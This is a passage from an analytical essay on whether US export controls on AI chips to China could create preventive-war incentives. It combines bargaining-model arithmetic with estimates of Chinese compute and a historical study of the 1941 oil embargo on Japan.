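A gradual weakening of the controls is less dangerous than a sudden collapse, but only if it is slow enough. Suppose the odds in the running example fall by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points over five years. The declining state can just tolerate this, because it can accept larger losses as its odds get worse. Now suppose stricter controls limit the first two falls to 1 and 2 points but then weaken faster, making the next three falls 4, 6 and 7 points. The total is still 20 points, but in the fourth year war is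 worth 5.3 and peace only 5.23, so the state attacks. After three years the stricter controls would have looked more successful, since the odds would have fallen by 7 points instead of 9.

### When a delay is as good as permanent

A delay can end the danger if something changes before the shift resumes. For example, the declining state might build better defences. Sytsma recommends using the time gained from controls to develop safeguards and defences, focusing on the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. Those inputs may stay scarce after the models become easy to get.

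In the lapse example, the declining state has one year to prepare. To remove its motive for attacking in the second year, its defences would have to keep its later chance of winning at about 0.61 instead of 0.50, cancelling roughly 11 of the 16 percentage points it expects to lose. The defences should also protect against the new capability without improving the state's odds before the shift, because better odds then would strengthen its motive to start a war.

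The rising state's own defences can also reduce the danger, by increasing the harm an attacker would suffer. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that governments worried about an AI-assisted attack could move missile submarines into inland waters such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy's navy. He notes that time lags could matter for conventional forces, because defenders benefit from having time to adjust. In the running example, even a sudden shift would not lead to war if Chinese forces were so secure that attacking them would bring the United States losses equal to 60 per cent or more of the value of what is in dispute. Making Chinese forces harder to destroy would remove the motive for war more reliably than another year of controls, though an American official might regret the change.

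The two states' aims may also change. A smaller dispute has the same effect as a costlier war. With a cost of 1, the disputed benefit would have to shrink from 10 to about 1.7 for the declining state to tolerate the sudden fall from 0.70 to 0.50, so a partial improvement in relations would not be enough in this example. But some rivalries do end, and a power shift that would have been alarming during one may cause little concern afterwards.

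A settlement could make a delay permanent, but Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept one that keeps it permanently in second place. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that timing matters too. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe find that deals to stop nuclear programmes are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early deal and carry on with its programme. If the same applied to AI, a delay might make both sides wait for a crisis before they agreed on anything.

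Finally, a lead in AI may stop mattering. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may prevail. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a much larger economy, but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. If AI leaves this kind of deterrence intact, a rival that catches up in AI gains little power over the vital interests of a state with secure nuclear forces. But if that is already true of the United States and China, chip denial is not what keeps the peace between them.

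### An advantage that is about to expire

The lapse example assumed that everyone knew when the controls would fail. If they could fail at any time, the declining state may attack while they are still working. In the five-year example, war is worth 6. Waiting in the first year is worth 6.04 if the controls hold for the rest of that year, but 4.6 if they collapse and the odds fall straight to 0.50. The declining state therefore attacks at once if it thinks the chance of a collapse is above about 3 per cent. That threshold rises to 7 per cent in the second year, 17 per cent in the third and 44 per cent in the fourth, because the state has less left to lose.

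Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, examine this problem with a model in which one state has a powerful new military technology and chance determines when its rival gets it. If the probability is the same every year, the leader attacks when:

p₁ − a + kq(p₁ − p₂) > 1 + kq(a + b)

p₁ is the leader's chance of winning while it has a monopoly on the technology, p₂ is its chance once both states have it, and q is the yearly probability that the rival will acquire the technology. The war reduces the leader's payoff by a and the rival's by b in every year that follows, and k stands for d/(1 − d), which is 9 when d is 0.9.

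Suppose p₁ is 0.90, p₂ is 0.50, and a and b are both 0.1, which adds up to the same loss of 1 as before. The leader attacks if q is above about 11 per cent. Controls that hold q at 5 per cent therefore remove the motive, but it returns if they weaken and q rises to 15 per cent. If the monopoly were worth less than 20 points, the leader would not attack even if it were certain to lose it next year. The condition is harder to satisfy than Fearon's because in this model the leader keeps what peace saves after the shift.

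Bas and Coe show that when q rises over time, the leader's motive for war grows until q levels off. A leader that expects to keep its monopoly for years has good reason to put off the losses of war and strike only when the rival is close to success. By this logic, chip denial may be most dangerous towards the end. A long quiet period under the controls would not show that the motive had gone, because the model also predicts quiet when the leader intends to attack later.

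The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 may have followed part of this pattern. American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet nuclear test in about 1953, but it came in 1949. Historians usually say the United States did not attack because of the military effort required or because of moral objections. Bas and Coe suggest that American leaders may also have thought they could wait. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, the United States built up its forces in only two years, so it could have done the same earlier had it seen a need. Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show which explanation is right. The United States did not attack after 1949 either, so nobody can tell whether a more accurate forecast would have led to war.

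The forecast was mistaken partly because some American analysts believed that the United States had cornered the market in fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs require. They also had little information about the Soviet programme and didn't know how many spies had penetrated their own. The belief about fissile material is especially relevant to chip denial, because confidence in a supply restriction helped convince the Americans that they had more time than they did. That confidence may even have helped to keep the peace, since a government that believes its controls are working has less reason to consider an attack.

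Bas and Coe's clearest case of an expiring advantage leading to war comes from New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships sold muskets to Maori tribes on the northern coast, who then attacked tribes further south that had none. The northern tribes could expect the traders to reach their rivals soon, and Bas and Coe argue that they fought to use their advantage while it lasted. The Musket Wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. The attackers also had old feuds to pursue and could take captives, so the preventive motive was probably not the only one. Muskets also let them attack with few losses of their own, which would not be possible in a war between nuclear powers.

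The prospect of such an attack can create a danger before either side has the technology. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears a worse peace rather than a later war, because every shift favours the same rival. Bas and Coe allow power to shift first one way and then the other, so a state may attack early because it expects whichever side gets the technology first to fight to keep it. They think this may have contributed to the Six-Day War of 1967. According to some recent historians, Israel feared that Egypt would attack its nuclear programme, though Bas and Coe note that other historians dispute this.

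A rival that expects to be attacked just before it succeeds has a reason to hide how close it is. In Debs and Monteiro's account of Iraq, secrecy is dangerous because nobody can tell whether a weapons programme exists. In Bas and Coe's model, the leading state knows the programme exists and is unsure only of its progress. Secrecy makes an attack less likely in that case because the leading state never sees a clear last chance. China's AI industry fits Bas and Coe's model better, since its existence is public. Closer American monitoring of Chinese training runs could therefore prevent attacks based on exaggerated fears, but it could also reveal when an attack would be most tempting.

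Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, reach a related conclusion about states developing nuclear weapons. Unless the two sides make a deal, the state observing the programme waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Policies that delay a programme or improve monitoring may encourage a state to pursue nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that a slow programme gives the observing state less cause to attack soon, which makes the programme safer to start.

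When one control stops working, the denying state may be able to keep its advantage by adding another. When Chinese companies rented chips abroad to get around shipment limits, the United States extended the controls to rented computing and did not have to consider force. An attack becomes more tempting when the denying state has no further restrictions to add and expects its rival to catch up soon. Even then, the main risk is sabotage, cyberattacks or a limited strike, rather than full-scale war.

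## How far chip controls have slowed China's computing power

Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The centre has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Ben Cottier's November 2026 report *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

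Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. One H100-equivalent is the peak processing speed of an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch's analysts used satellite images to see which buildings were finished and which cooling fans were turning. They estimated the site's power supply from its cooling equipment, and the number of chips from company disclosures and chip efficiency.

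China's compute can grow quickly without gaining on that of the United States. Horinger's capacity more than quadrupled in the 14 months to August 2026, but the record for the largest single site has grown about as fast, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same pace, that will be only about 2 per cent of the largest site's capacity.

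Only the change in the ratio of American to Chinese compute matters in the bargaining models. The ratio would be roughly constant if chip denial had frozen the balance, shrinking slowly if it had only slowed China's catching up, and shrinking faster each year if the controls were eroding.

### China's stock of compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use and estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence that the true figure lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million. A second, independent ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that China's models need, is nearly the same.

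| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. The estimate for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies. The estimate for rented chips is the largest and least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

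Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Epoch started from public allegations covering almost 300,000, most of them in two cases. It then adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total. It combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of grey-market dealers in China and how much each sells. Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

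Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China 15 per cent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and the United States about 75 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. Because these estimates are not directly comparable, they do not show that China's share fell from 15 to 5 per cent. But Epoch AI does find that the Chinese-owned share, measured consistently, has decreased over time.

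### Chip output up to 2030

To keep its share of the world's compute, China has to add chips as fast as everyone else. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google.

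Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and half use a slower kind. The memory controls will therefore not have their full effect until 2027. Sytsma's framework describes controls that weaken with age, but a control can grow stronger for a while as the rival uses up its stockpile.

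Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would fall from almost 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1 per cent in 2028. But the 2026 figure includes chips with foreign or slower memory. Without those chips, Nvidia's advantage shrinks from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. China's own industry is catching up from a very low base, while the country's total supply falls behind because it is losing imports.

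Huawei's output could grow much faster after 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least twelve times as many as in 2028. That would be 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output. If Nvidia's output continued to grow 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's 2030 output would be only 2 or 3 per cent of Nvidia's that year.

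China has more compute every year, but the American lead is growing, so the hardware evidence so far does not match a freeze, a slowdown or an eroding delay. On this measure China is the declining state, and the United States has no relative decline to prevent by force. An eroding delay becomes more plausible around 2030 if Chinese factories expand as fast as the optimistic scenario assumes.

The November 2026 rule on remote access could widen the lead abruptly, because it affects rented chips, the largest item in ChinaTalk's table. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented compute in South-East Asia, and that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. If China lost all its rented chips and nothing else changed, its stock would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.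 The actual loss will depend on how many licences the Commerce Department grants and how well it enforces the rule.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

China's best AI models are only months behind America's. Most measurements of this gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which run only through their owners' services. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind the best closed models is a rough guide to how far China trails America.

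The measured lag depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general ability index, but in October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the secret tests may measure the lag more accurately.

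It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. In the same study, it was smallest in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which relies on a single index, finds instead that it peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and fell to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. One release can change the measured lag by several months, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released two important models within weeks of each other in the winter of 2024–25.

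China's gap in chips looks larger than its gap in models partly because the first is expressed as a multiple and the second in months. Horinger has about a fourteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. In August 2026 it had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what the largest site listed by Epoch AI had in August 2024. The largest sites grow so quickly that a fourteenfold gap amounts to a lag of only two years.

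Chinese developers have several ways to make up most of those two years. The cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly, as Toner pointed out, so a follower needs less compute than the leader did. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GLM-5.4 is built on a model with 750 billion.

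Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, is another shortcut. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for a larger model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The report relies on one unnamed person for this, but such a delay would make sense only if distillation had been saving Z.AI a lot of work.

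Published research helps followers avoid some failed experiments. The leader can read a follower's papers too, but has less to learn from them. Chinese companies have also trained models on rented and smuggled chips, which a count of legally owned hardware leaves out.

A shortage of compute is more obvious once a model has many users. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips for a few months, but running it takes chips for every hour that people or AI agents use it. Tom's Hardware reported that after the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model, it stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve its existing ones.

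The two gaps therefore matter for different kinds of power. If a few copies of a model could break into an enemy's command network, the six- or seven-month gap in cybersecurity would be the relevant one. If military strength came from running millions of AI agents in factories, laboratories and headquarters, the gap in compute would matter more. The compute gap may also be widening faster than raw processing speed suggests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. China gets few of the newest chips, so it probably gained less from that growth.

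A large compute gap could also widen the model gap. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the country with more chips can run more of these systems and test more ideas. A lag of a few months in 2026 is poor evidence of how large the lag would be at that point.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics say the controls force Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which builds up the competitor that Washington fears. Chips improve partly through use, because demanding customers find faults in the hardware and its software. Epoch AI thinks the controls could start a cycle of use and improvement by pushing AI developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips. It judges that this cycle has barely begun and that Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

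Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, are more impressed. They consider the software around Huawei's chips already mature, and expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei technology by 2028 or even 2027. In their account, each company has what the other lacks, since Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to show how well its chips work and DeepSeek cannot buy enough compute. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Ascend chips.

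DeepSeek has since published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on these chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that with few users, Huawei's newest chip produced text at 94 per cent of the speed of an unnamed competitor's chip. The article puts the Huawei chip's total throughput, which determines how many users it can serve, at only 33 per cent of the competitor's for reading prompts and 42 per cent for writing answers. A customer would therefore need two or three Huawei chips to replace each of the competitor's.

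Training is harder. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia but has no plans to train on them. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output of that chip model at about twice that number. Other companies may have got further. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

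Moonshot's expectations suggest that Chinese chips cannot yet replace foreign ones. The company usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that this interval could stretch to a year or longer if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute. It would have no reason to expect such a delay if it could easily buy or rent equivalent chips in China.

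Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. Restricting Nvidia's sales raises demand for Huawei's chips, while restricting memory and chipmaking machines limits how many Huawei can make. The Chinese foundry SMIC was already running its most advanced stable production line at more than 93 per cent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Extra orders therefore cannot quickly become extra chips, but they can pay for new factories, which would produce chips around the end of the decade.

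China could also become self-sufficient without catching up. A country that made all its own AI chips, but only 1 per cent as many as Nvidia, would be safe from further export controls and still far behind. This might be the worst result for the denying state, because it would have no economic means left to slow a rival that was starting to grow faster.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In the late 1960s the Soviet government chose to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s. Soviet computing remained years behind America's until the Soviet Union collapsed.

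CoCom was probably not the main reason the Soviet industry stayed weak. Soviet factories had little incentive to innovate, and they started late because they copied old designs. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, compete with one another, hire from a large pool of engineers and sell to customers around the world. The Soviet case shows that denial does not always produce a strong domestic industry, but it is weak evidence about what Huawei will do.

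CoCom also had trouble keeping its members together. It applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union until Britain dropped the stricter rules in 1957 and other members followed. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet navy's suppliers advanced milling equipment for submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though the navy had begun quieting them before the machines arrived.

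The Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity with the United States around 1970 despite its poor computers. Its wide lag in an important technology did not leave it equally far behind in nuclear weapons, the kind of power that mattered most between the two states.

### China's compute without the controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between the compute China has and what it would have had without them. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for China, allows a rough estimate. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. In several smuggling cases that Epoch lists, H100s originally sold for about $25,000 each. At that price, the same money would have bought about 720,000 of them. Buying H20s instead of H100s therefore left China with about 500,000 fewer H100-equivalents, which is less than Epoch's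 central estimate of what smugglers brought in. The H20 is also unusually good at running finished models, so the real loss was smaller than the difference in processing speed.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these exports would have roughly doubled the stock that ChinaTalk counted.

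Even so, they might only have kept China's share steady. A simple calculation starts from ChinaTalk's 14 per cent and adds Epoch's estimates of what Huawei and Nvidia will make in 2026. China's share falls to about 8 per cent if it gets none of Nvidia's chips, and is about 15 per cent if it gets three million H200s. The calculation leaves out new smuggling, new rentals and other companies' chips, but it suggests how much a strict policy can matter in a single year.

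American controls explain only part of the difference, because Beijing also limits imports. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted them. Tom's Hardware reported that American regulators require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. A company that obeyed both governments could hardly use an H200 at all. Nvidia no longer counts on any data-centre revenue from China.

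China would very probably have more computing power without the controls, but the available figures do not show how much more. Beijing might have bought more freely if the controls had not made it doubt American supplies, but it was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips well before October 2022, notably in the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015. Without the controls, Chinese companies would also have had less reason to smuggle chips, rent them abroad or design models that need fewer of them. Nvidia's supply was limited too, so more chips for China would have meant fewer for other customers.

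### From compute to the odds of winning a war

None of these estimates measures military power, so they don't show how chips affect the odds of winning a war. An invented rule can illustrate how much that link matters. Suppose the American chance of winning changes by a fixed number of percentage points each time the American lead in compute doubles or halves.

In the running example, the United States would attack if its chance of winning, now 0.70, were about to fall by more than 4.4 points in a year. If each halving of its lead cost it two points, the lead would have to shrink to less than a quarter of its present size within a year, and nothing in the chip data suggests that it could. If each halving cost ten points, the lead would have to shrink by only about 26 per cent, which a change in export policy might achieve.

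The same rule applies to China. If it lost all its rented compute, the rest of the world would have about 10 times as much compute as China, up from about 6 times. If each doubling of that ratio raised the American chance of winning by two percentage points, the loss would raise it by only about 1.5 points. If each doubling added ten points, the rise would be about 7 points, not far below the rise of about 9 that would give China a motive to attack in the example.

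Data on chips are more useful for judging how much warning each side would have. The buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of construction to full operation, and were visible to satellites throughout. A shift that depended on new Chinese factories and data centres would therefore be slow and visible. A better algorithm, a stolen model or a decision in Washington to sell several million chips could change the balance within months, and only the sale would be likely to be detectable in advance.

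## Why a denied state may choose war: theory and Japan in 1941

In the bargaining models described so far, a rising state never wants to fight, because each year of peace improves its position. This assumes that its growth is secure. If a stronger state can cut off the imports that growth requires, or take most of what growth produces, peace is worth less to the rising state, and it may start a war itself.

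*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes an *economic hold-up* problem, in which a state invests less in its growth because a stronger state can cut off its inputs or take part of the gains. For example, a country might not build oil refineries if its main supplier of crude could stop shipments or raise the price once the refineries were finished. The supplier can promise fair treatment, but the promise is hard to believe because the supplier would gain by breaking it. In this model the leading state cannot commit itself to future restraint, whereas in Fearon's the rising state cannot.

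### How hold-up can lead to war

The model has a hegemon and a challenger, which correspond to the denying state and the denied state. Each period of peace proceeds as follows:

1. The denied state decides how much to invest and pays for it.
2. The investment produces output, and the denying state either offers a division of it or declares war.
3. The denied state accepts the offer or fights.
4. If it accepts, the denying state can still take an extra payment from it.

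The winner of a war keeps all the output from then on and can invest without interference. Both states suffer losses from the war in the period when it breaks out and in every later one.

The denied state expects the extra payment, so it insists on a larger share beforehand to cover it. The denying state offers just enough to match what the denied state could get by fighting. A denied state with a one-in-five chance of winning therefore keeps only a fifth of any additional output, but pays the full cost of the investment that produces it. As a result, it invests too little, which leaves the two states less to share.

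A hypothetical example shows the size of the loss from hold-up. Suppose output is twice the square root of investment, and each unit of investment costs 1. A state that keeps everything it produces invests 1 and gets 2, for a net output of 1. A denied state with a chance p of winning a war invests only p² and produces 2p, for a net output of 2p − p². The loss is therefore 1 − (2p − p²), or (1 − p)².

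With two periods and d = 0.9, war breaks out in the first period if:

d × (1 − p)² > (1 + d) × C

C is the two states' combined cost of war per period, and p is the denied state's chance of winning in the second period. The left side is the growth lost under peace in the second period, in today's terms. The right side is the cost of war over both periods.

| Denied state's later chance of winning (p) | Investment under peace | Net output under peace | Output lost | War pays if the combined cost per period is below |
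|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Suppose the denied state has a 0.2 chance of winning a war in either period, and war costs each state 0.1 per period. When the states bargain in the first period, the denied state has already made its investment, and they have an output of 0.4 to divide. The winner of a war would get this 0.4 and an unrestricted net output of 1 in the next period, together worth 1.3 in today's terms. After the costs of war, the denied state expects 0.07 from fighting and the denying state expects 0.85, for a total of 0.92. Peace gives them a total of only 0.72, so no division of it can give both states as much as they expect from fighting.

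Weakness makes war less promising for the denied state, but it also worsens the peace terms, because the state cannot threaten war to get better ones. In the table, a weaker state is therefore more likely to end up at war. The condition for war depends only on the state's later strength. A state whose chance of winning is about to rise from 0.1 to 0.2 will still end up at war if the combined cost is below 0.30. If its chance were about to rise to 0.6, war would occur only if the combined cost were below 0.08. Growing stronger makes war less likely in this model but does not rule it out.

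The result also depends on what the denying state could gain from victory. In the example, it expects 0.85 from war mainly because it would take over its rival's economy and run it at full efficiency. If it could get nothing from that economy after the first period, war would be worth only 0.58 to the two states together, even before subtracting the costs of war, compared with 0.72 from peace. In this two-period case, peace would be worth more than war whatever the denied state's chance of winning. A denying state that cannot profit from conquest would therefore rather offer its rival better terms than fight. This makes the model better suited to colonial conquest, which Monteiro and Debs suggest as another application, than to a war in which the stronger state has no plans to exploit the loser's economy.

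A second version of the model lets a state's income add to its military strength. This gives the denying state a further reason to take what it can, to keep its rival weak, but only if the rival is already fairly strong. In the invented case, the denying state gains from its rival's growing strength until the rival's chance of winning reaches 0.5, because a stronger rival invests more and leaves more to share.

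When the interaction continues indefinitely, very patient states can have both peace and full investment only if one extra payment would not weaken the denied state too much. With the same output as before and a combined war cost of 0.1 per period, the payment can reduce the denied state's chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. Monteiro and Debs conclude that war is less likely when trade institutions make it costly for the denying state to single out one country, or when the denied state can get supplies from its own sphere of influence.

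### Japan's oil and the advance south

Monteiro and Debs apply their theory to Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941. Japan was much weaker than the United States but catching up. Its economy rose from 15 per cent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940, partly because the Great Depression held back American growth.

Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil and bought 75 to 80 per cent of those imports from the United States, according to Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009). The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced only 3 per cent of the world's oil but were the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs. The war Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 made it more dependent on American supplies.

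The United States opposed the war in China and gradually restricted trade. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan. In July 1940 it stopped selling Japan high-octane aviation fuel and some grades of scrap iron and steel. It extended the ban to all scrap iron in September, to iron ore and steel in December, and to copper in January 1941. Japan signed an alliance with Germany and Italy in September 1940, which convinced many American officials that Japanese expansion was part of a joint plan with Hitler.

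Japanese negotiators tried to secure oil from the Dutch colonial government, but the talks broke down on 18 June 1941. Four days later Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Some Japanese leaders, including the foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, wanted Japan to join the attack, but a conference in the emperor's presence on 2 July gave priority to expansion in South-East Asia. The decision, *Japanese Imperial Policy* (1941), commits the government to its programme "no matter what obstacles may be encountered" and accepts the risk of war with Britain and the United States. It also provides for further diplomacy, with preparations for war to go ahead if the talks fail.

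Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, now southern Vietnam and Cambodia, at the end of July. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a post-war Japanese account, one purpose was to frighten the Dutch into agreeing to terms on oil.

### The embargo of July 1941

Roosevelt's *Statement on the Executive Order on Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets* (1941) announced on 26 July that the government was taking control of all trade involving Japanese interests. Japanese buyers now needed a licence to export American goods and a permit to pay for them.

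Record argues that Roosevelt did not intend to stop all oil sales. He had told his interior secretary, Harold Ickes, that he would put a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then". He also believed a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. But officials who favoured a harder line, led by Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every application. Roosevelt discovered this in August and left the ban in place, perhaps because he thought a reversal would look like a retreat.

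Lehmann (2009) disagrees, arguing that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from the years after the First World War. *The US bans oil exports to all aggressor countries*, a note from the Japanese historical archive JACAR, gives this view some support. It records that Washington announced the ban on 1 August, a week after warning Japan's ambassador. The dispute matters more for judging Roosevelt than for explaining Tokyo's response, because the oil stopped either way and Japanese leaders could not know whether he might have preferred a milder policy.

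Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too. Together the three governments cut off 50 to 75 per cent of Japan's foreign trade. The post-war Japanese account describes the embargo as a complete surprise to the government and the military command, despite the warning. Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, but for much less time if it fought a major campaign.

### From September to Pearl Harbor

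At another conference before the emperor on 6 September, Japan's leaders decided to complete preparations for war by early October while continuing negotiations. Teiichi Suzuki, who headed the government's Planning Board, warned that Japan's liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942 even with strict civilian rationing. A briefing paper argued that concessions would bring only a temporary peace, and that the United States was sure to "demand more and more concessions" once its forces were stronger. Officials in Tokyo thus reasoned much as the theory predicts, though they feared losing territory as well as trade.

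On 24 September the army and navy chiefs of staff pressed the government to choose between war and peace by 15 October. They wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked, so they had to begin by mid-November. According to JACAR, the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, still saw room for an agreement with Washington at a meeting of five ministers on 12 October. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe resigned five days later, and the army minister, Hideki Tojo, replaced him.

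Tojo's government reconsidered the decision but faced the same shortage. On 30 October the Planning Board presented a forecast for a war beginning in December, when Japan would have 8.4 million tons of oil at home.

| Year of war | Oil expected from captured fields (million tons) | Stock left at the end of the year (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.60 | 0.15 |
| Third | 5.30 | 0.70 |

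These figures imply that Japan would use 5 million tons in the second year and end the year with about eleven days' supply. The board expected that if Japan waited until March 1942 to attack, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the war's second year. Its plan for the wider economy assumed that Japan would lose no more than about a million tons of shipping a year, which proved far too optimistic.

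On 5 November Japan's leaders agreed to go to war in early December unless negotiations succeeded by 1 December. Their diplomats had two offers. Under Plan A, Japan would withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of a peace settlement there, but keep some in parts of north China, Mongolia and the island of Hainan. Under Plan B, Japan would promise not to invade any more of South-East Asia. In return, the United States would restore trade, supply oil, help Japan get materials from the Dutch East Indies and stop obstructing Japan's efforts to make peace with China on Japanese terms. Record thinks Roosevelt could not have accepted these demands.

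The American reply of 26 November required Japan to withdraw from Indochina and China, but Japanese leaders were still unsure exactly what the United States wanted. The foreign minister said on 1 December that he believed, but did not know, that the demand covered Manchuria, which Japan had occupied since 1931.

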